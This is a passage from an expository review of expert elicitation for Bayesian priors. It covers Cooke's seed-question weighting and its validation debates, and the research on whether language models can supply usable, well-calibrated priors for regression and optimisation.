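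In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) confirmed the half of Clemen's results that he checked, but argued that Clemen's method was unfair. Colson and Cooke explain why with a coin that lands heads exactly half the time. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other 20%, so on the full record they deserve equal weight. If one tail is removed, the remaining record favours the first expert by four to one, and the pool gives the missing tail a probability of 32% instead of 50%. The same happens with every toss, because removing a result always raises the weight of whoever predicted it badly.

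Later tests therefore removed several seeds at once.

| Test | Seeds used to set the weights | Studies or runs in which Cooke's weights won |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | All but one | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke (2008) | Half | 20 of 26 |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 80% | 42 of 49 |

The last set of studies extends the one before it, so the four results aren't all independent. Colson and Cooke also mention two analyses by other researchers who removed one seed question at a time. The first found a significant advantage for Cooke's weights across 28 studies, and the second found no significant one across 40.

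Cooke's weights won 42 of 49 comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck, but the comparisons were scored on the product of calibration and information. On the held-out seeds, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. They won because their distributions were narrower. With ten seeds, each test has only two questions, which is too few to expose an overconfident pool. Suppose a well-calibrated pool has 90% intervals that cover half the range, and an overconfident pool has intervals 41% as wide that contain the truth only half the time. Over many two-question tests, the overconfident pool would win with an average product of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for the well-calibrated pool, but it would lose easily with ten questions per test.

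The real pools weren't that overconfident. If every test had two questions, average scores of 0.54 and 0.43 would mean that 90% intervals contain the truth roughly 88% and 75% of the time. By the crossover rule, a prior still helps on average at every sample size if coverage is at least about 75%. Cooke's weights therefore seem to produce usable priors, but with little margin for further overconfidence.

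Experts differ in ways that persist from one question to the next, though some critics suspected that the differences were mostly luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study. The real panel's average calibration score exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas this would be expected in only two or three if the differences were luck.

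Calleo's reanalysis weakens the inference from performance on held-out seed questions to performance on new ones. When seed questions share a cause, an expert who happened to be right about that cause does well on both the seeds that set the weights and the held-out seeds. Splitting the seeds at random can't distinguish this from good calibration, and shuffling may have the same problem. In Calleo's simulations of panels facing entirely new questions, Cooke's weights without an optimised cut-off had errors 13% to 19% lower than equal weights. With the cut-off, which gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts, they did little or no better than equal weights. Correcting the scores for dependence made them fairer to individual experts but didn't improve the predictions. These results depend on how Calleo designed the simulated experts, but they suggest that analysts should be wary of discarding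 most of a panel.

### From seed questions to the real ones

Nearly all this evidence comes from using some seed questions to predict others. Answers to the real questions rarely come soon enough to check, which is usually why someone consulted experts. Good performance on seed questions should carry over when the real question closely resembles them, as when experts forecast next year's figure for a quantity they follow. It is a weaker guide to performance on questions about a new treatment or an unfamiliar technology.

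The motor neurone disease study had both this problem and the problem of too few seed questions. Cooke's method gave zero weight to the specialist who had trouble with the four questions about numbers per 100,000. Without those questions, the same specialist would have had the largest weight, 45%. Williams and colleagues cite a calculation that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration, while most studies have about ten seed questions.

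In addition, the specialists had helped to collect all the results from the new diagnostic test, so all ten seed questions were about the disease and existing methods of diagnosis. A specialist's answers could show how well she knew those methods, but the trial required an estimate of how often the new test would detect the disease six months earlier.

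## Whether language models can stand in for experts

Specialists are hard to recruit, and it is hard to find enough seed questions to test them on. A large language model, a neural network trained on a vast collection of writing to predict the next piece of text, can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so some researchers ask one to supply the prior. The expertise then comes from a large dataset, but the prior is still an explicit distribution that people can inspect and combine with a few observations.

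### Asking for a centre and a scale

Zou and Liu use a typical prompt. It instructs the language model to answer as an expert statistician who hasn't seen the data, describes the dataset, and gives the name and meaning of each input. For every input, the language model returns the mean and standard deviation of a normal prior on the regression coefficient, with a sentence of explanation.

Suppose an analyst wants to predict house prices from floor area, with both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The language model's answer is 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Twenty sales on their own suggest a coefficient of 0.1. If prices vary around the line with a standard deviation of 0.8, the prior counts as (0.8/0.2)², or 16 sales, and the posterior mean is

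(16 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.1) / 36 = 0.23

With several inputs, the calculation uses matrices:

posterior mean = (S₀⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ²)⁻¹ × (S₀⁻¹m₀ + Xᵀy/σ²)

Here m₀ contains the language model's means, S₀ has the squares of its standard deviations on the diagonal, X and y are the observed inputs and outcomes, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is still a weighted average of prior and data, but it allows for correlations between the inputs. The analyst queries the language model only once, and the prompt contains no patient records.

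### AutoElicit and six months of labels

The best-known case for the method comes from researchers who monitor people with dementia at home. They wanted to predict urinary tract infections from sensor readings, but a health professional had to analyse a urine sample for each label. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) had a language model rewrite each of the two parts of its instructions ten times, then paired the rewrites to make 100 versions of the prompt. The model gave a normal prior for every coefficient in response to each version, and the final prior was a mixture of all 100.

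They tested priors from GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 on six datasets. Four were public medical datasets on heart disease, diabetes, thyroid disease and breast cancer, and one was artificial, with the true formula given in the prompt. The sixth was their own infection data, with 371 labelled days from 78 people, which no language model could have seen in training. At every sample size on every dataset, at least one of the three language models gave the best result. On the infection data, all three beat the comparison prior throughout. With about 15 labels, the regression using language model priors reached an accuracy that the regression using the comparison prior reached only 220 days later in the study.

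That comparison prior was normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient, which is easy to beat. Zou and Liu measured the typical size of prediction errors (the root mean squared error) on the same diabetes dataset. With 20 patients, the error was 0.972 under that prior and 0.846 under a prior from Claude Opus 4.7. But a prior centred on zero, with its scale set by empirical Bayes, gave 0.852. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from assuming that the effects were small, which doesn't require a language model. Capstick and colleagues don't report this comparison for the infection data, so some of the 220 days may also come from assuming small effects.

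An analyst could also put the labelled examples in the prompt and ask the language model for predictions directly (in-context learning). To compare this with eliciting a prior, Capstick and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo for predictions on made-up inputs without showing it any examples, then fitted a linear model to recover the coefficients its predictions implied. These were often close to zero and differed from the coefficients it gave when asked for a prior. With 25 examples in the prompt, its predictions changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires on the diabetes data but not on the heart disease data. On two other datasets, the predictions were too far from linear to check.

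According to the paper's abstract, elicited priors consistently outperform in-context learning, but in the paper's detailed comparison, the better method depended on the task. GPT-3.5-turbo is also several generations old. More recent work suggests that the gap between what language models state and how they act may be narrowing. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that in diagnosis tasks, language models' decisions contained information about the patient that their stated probabilities left out, although the strongest models' decisions contained only a little such information.

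### An answer worth about five observations

In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and Andreas measured how much data a language model's prior is worth. They defined 178 statistics by applying randomly chosen filters to large datasets about jobs, company finance and health. One example is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The answer can be calculated from the records but is unlikely to appear in any text. Each language model gave a probability distribution for each statistic, and the researchers compared its mean with an estimate from a few randomly chosen records.

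The table shows the results for OpenAI's o4-mini. The first two columns of percentages are for the prior alone, and the last two show how often adding the prior to the records improved the estimate.

| Data | Prior closer than 5 records | Prior closer than 30 records | Prior improves on 5 records | Prior improves on 30 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs (Glassdoor) | 37% | 9% | 71% | 71% |
| Company finance (PitchBook) | 51% | 51% | 70% | 82% |
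| Health (NHANES) | 74% | 38% | 70% | 50% |

Across the language models, Renda and colleagues put the value of a prior at about five records. This figure comes from comparing answers with the truth, whereas experts' effective sample sizes are calculated from their stated uncertainty. The finance priors compared well with 30 records, probably because a few enormous deals make averages from small samples unreliable. The jobs priors were poor on their own but still useful when combined with records, partly because they were too wide, which let the records correct them easily.

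The wording of a question can considerably change the width of the interval a person gives. Renda and colleagues asked language models for a distribution's parameters, for its quantiles, or for a mean and standard deviation, and found no important difference between these, or when they changed the system prompt or the reasoning effort.

### Intervals that usually miss

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven language models 400 questions about personality, health and jobs, and requested a 95% interval for each answer. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the language model and its settings, which is worse than most results for human experts. If the errors are roughly normal, even the intervals with 44% coverage should have been 3.4 times as wide, and a prior built from them would have 11 times the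 weight it should.

The wording may explain some of the difference. One published question asks what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", with a 95% confidence interval, but doesn't define "extremely high". A confidence interval also usually describes a survey's sampling error, which is tiny when thousands of people respond. Renda and colleagues explicitly asked for uncertainty about the true average and found milder overconfidence. For jobs and health, more than 80% of the true values fell within two standard deviations of the mean given by the best language models they tested, compared with 95% for a well-calibrated normal distribution.

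Larger language models did better. Claude Opus 4.5 had a typical error of about 23% of the true value, and its intervals contained the truth 43% of the time. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had a typical error of about 90%, and its intervals contained the truth about 10% of the time. More reasoning made the intervals wider relative to the estimates but did not consistently improve accuracy or coverage. In a small experiment, web search made the answers worse overall, raising the typical error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. GPT-5.2 seemed to improve, but the difference could be due to chance.

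The language models' accuracy also depended on the subject. When asked for percentages, they were closer to the truth than a guess of 50% in 89% of cases on personality questions, but in only 61% on questions from the American health survey. Their typical answer to the health questions was 18%, while the typical true value was 40%.

Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with a method called conformal prediction. They set aside 30% of the questions, divided the error of each answer by the width of its interval, and found the value q that about 95% of these ratios did not exceed. The corrected interval for a new question is then

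best guess ± q × original width

If q is 2, for example, the new interval is four times as wide as the original. This correction brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. The questions set aside serve the same purpose as Cooke's seed questions, and a language model can answer hundreds of them. But the correction is reliable only if the new question resembles those set aside, so it can't guarantee good coverage for an untested drug.

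### Remembering or reasoning

A language model might give good coefficients for a public dataset because its training text included a tutorial with the answers. Zou and Liu therefore ran several controls, using Claude Opus 4.7 and a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

With the inputs' names replaced by labels such as "feature_1" and the descriptions removed, Claude returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient, and Gemini's means were zero or close to it. So the useful information came from the names, though this result doesn't show whether the models were relying on understanding or memory.

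The next test used 1,434 house sales recorded in New York City between 20 May and 30 June 2026, after the language models' training had ended. With 20 sales, Gemini's prior reduced the prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best prior centred on zero. The advantage fell to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared by 100. Gemini could not have memorised these sales, but it could have learned from older text that larger houses cost more. A human expert would rely on the same sort of knowledge, so this is a weak objection to using the prior.

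In another test, Zou and Liu gave the columns of the housing data neutral names and attached the descriptions to the wrong columns. In all 20 scrambled versions, Gemini's answers followed the descriptions. When Zou and Liu kept the original names on 28 problems and scrambled only the descriptions, the answers hardly changed on 17. A misleading column name could therefore distort the answers more than a misleading description.

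Finally, they generated data from formulas for the pressure drop in a pipe, the speed at which particles settle in a fluid, and a company's costs. The prompt described the setting without giving the formula, and the coefficients did not exist in any text. Gemini gave the right sign for the coefficient of every input that affected the outcome and exactly zero for the others, but it got the sizes wrong. With 20 observations, its prior reduced the prediction error by 5% to 7% on two of the problems and made no difference on the third.

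This resembles what Dawes found in people, who choose variables and signs better than they weigh them. But the language models' weights still had some value. When Zou and Liu kept only the signs of the answers and set the size of every coefficient to 0.3, prediction errors rose by about 4% on three benchmarks and by more on a fourth.

### Help on six problems and harm on four

The table compares prediction errors with 20 observations on the main benchmarks. The language model is Gemini for New York and Claude for the others. The outcomes are standardised, so always predicting the average would give an error of roughly 1.

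| Benchmark | Best prior centred on zero | Language model's prior | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.691 | 0.756 |
| Diabetes | 0.852 | 0.846 | 0.878 |
| New York house prices | 1.074 | 1.011 | 1.085 |
| California house prices, real | 1.726 | 2.162 | 0.817 |
| The same, without extreme cases | 0.705 | 0.686 | 0.724 |

Interpolating between Zou and Liu's results for 20 and 35 observations suggests that the language model's prior replaced about seven sales in New York, three or four in the partly simulated California data, and two patients in the diabetes data. These estimates are similar to OpenEstimate's figure of five records. None of these methods made useful predictions from 20 New York sales.

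TabPFN, the network trained on invented tables, did worse than the language model's prior on three of the four benchmarks. It did far better on the real California data, but only because of a few extreme houses. Zou and Liu cite the 2025 version of TabPFN, so newer versions might do better. TabPFN also gives only predictions, while a prior leads to a distribution for each coefficient that a doctor or an economist can examine.

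To avoid choosing favourable datasets, Zou and Liu wrote down a selection rule before looking for more problems. The rule and a later extension produced 18 problems, all with priors from Gemini. With 20 observations, the prior clearly helped on six, made little difference on eight, and increased the error by more than 5% on four. The table shows the change in error relative to the best prior centred on zero, for the ten problems where Gemini's prior clearly helped or harmed. In the last column, the language model supplied only the prior's centre, and the scale came from the data.

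| Problem | Language model's scale | Scale set by the data |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use of buildings | −7.4% | −1.5% |
| Strength of concrete | −4.7% | −8.5% |
| Throat cancer survival (simulated) | −2.9% | +4.4% |
| Bicycle hire | −2.8% | −1.6% |
| Auction verification | −2.0% | +0.7% |
| Istanbul stock exchange | −1.7% | −0.7% |
| Voting rates | +8.8% | +4.7% |
| Survival after a heart attack (simulated) | +14.1% | +8.5% |
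| Air quality | +17.5% | +4.3% |
| Pollen (simulated) | +57.4% | +1.9% |

The largest loss was much bigger than the largest gain. Two of the four harmful cases are simulated datasets whose descriptions don't match how the numbers were generated, which would mislead a human expert too. The comparison is also demanding, because an analyst wouldn't know beforehand which of the priors centred on zero would be best. Even so, the results give little reason to trust the language model's own scale. Its 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the dataset. Estimating the scale from the data instead removed most of the harm and some of the benefit. A robust mixture, which gives the prior less weight when the data contradict it, kept the error within 7.5% of the best method's on every external problem.

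### Why twenty answers are no better than one

AutoElicit combines 100 answers, which would reduce error well if the answers' errors were independent. Zou and Liu found error correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased prompts, and different companies' language models (0.89 in the lowest comparison between companies). By the formula for correlated experts, 100 answers whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.05 independent ones. When Zou and Liu averaged 20 answers from Gemini, the result was no closer to the truth than a single answer.

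Multiplying the answers together as if they were independent can therefore make the result badly overconfident. For the diabetes data, the 90% intervals from one answer contained 76% of the true coefficients, but the intervals Zou and Liu got by multiplying 20 answers together contained only 10%. AutoElicit avoids this problem because its mixture works like a linear pool. Even so, agreement between Claude and Gemini is weak evidence that either is right.

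Much of the shared error arose because the language models mostly described each input's overall association with the outcome, whereas a regression coefficient describes the effect of one input when the others stay fixed. For example, houses with more bedrooms cost more largely because they are bigger, so an extra bedroom may add little to the price among houses with the same floor area. On the partly simulated California data, this confusion accounted for up to 97% of the squared error in the coefficients. Giving Gemini the correlations between inputs and asking for effects with the others fixed hardly helped.

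Human experts also struggle to state coefficients, and predictive elicitation avoids the problem by asking them about outcomes. An analyst could similarly ask a language model for the likely prices of particular houses and infer the coefficients from its answers. An earlier method by Henry Gouk and Boyan Gao is similar in that it has a language model invent cases and label them. Capstick and colleagues report better results from asking for the coefficients directly, so predictive elicitation may not easily solve the problem.

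Most of Zou and Liu's tests, including all 18 external problems, relied on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap language model. A stronger model might do better. On breast cancer data from 20 patients, Claude's prior improved predictions, while Gemini's made them worse. The tests covered only public datasets with 4 to 10 named inputs.

### One sentence from an expert

A language model can also help a human expert state a prior, which is closer to a facilitator's job. Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HAPBO*, use one this way in Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best setting of something when each trial is expensive. After every trial, a statistical model predicts the results of untried settings, and the software tries the most promising one next. In their method, HapBO, an expert describes in ordinary language where good settings are likely to be. The language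 model translates this into a fixed vocabulary, and a program turns it into a score π(x) between 0 and 1 for every setting x. The software then multiplies each setting's promise by

(1 − α) + α × π(x)

where α is the trust placed in the prior. Because α can't exceed 0.9, the multiplier never falls below 0.1. Even a setting the expert considers hopeless therefore stays in the search.

One test used recordings from electrodes on the motor cortex of six rats. The task was to find, within 12 trials, the electrode that produced the strongest response in a given muscle. With a prior from the language model alone, the search did no better than one without a prior. The researchers then added a sentence from someone who had run similar experiments, saying that the top row and the two outer columns of electrodes usually work best. With that addition, the search matched the final result of the search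 without a prior in fewer than half of the 12 trials. A prior based on data from 17 other rats did about as well.

Some of this gain may come from a rule in the software that gives more weight to a person's beliefs than to the language model's, and only one task was tested. But the result makes sense, because few people are likely to have written about which electrodes on a particular array work best. When Capstick and colleagues added three facts about urinary infections to their prompt, such as that patients wake more often at night, accuracy improved only slightly. GPT-3.5-turbo had already given those inputs the right sign, so an expert's time is probably best spent on knowledge that nobody has written down.

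Giroux and colleagues also tried newer language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, on artificial problems where the prompt contained an approximate formula. These models translated the formula into a prior more faithfully than the open model used in the other tests, but the searches ended with almost the same results.

### A fair test against human experts

None of these experiments included human experts answering the same questions, so they can't show whether a language model is a good substitute for an expert. Renda and colleagues mention that David Selby and colleagues compared language models' priors with those of human experts in published psychology studies. Agreement with experts doesn't show that either is right, and a language model may have been trained on the published answers.

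A better test would use quantities that nobody knows yet, such as clinical trial results due soon. A panel of specialists would state their priors using a protocol such as IDEA, and several language models would answer the same questions from the same evidence. The organisers would lock all the answers before the results came out. They would also include a prior based on earlier trials and a weakly informative one. Another group of specialists could work with a language model, to test whether the benefit seen with the rats carries over.

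The bronchiolitis trial would give one such comparison, but the doctors' priors have been public since 2022, so a language model could repeat them. One trial would also be far too few. If specialists' 90% intervals contained the truth 65% of the time and a language model's 45%, a study would need about 100 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Language models could answer those in minutes. Doctors would need more than 2,000 hours in total, assuming 15 doctors and two quantities per workshop and the three hours per doctor that the bronchiolitis workshops took.
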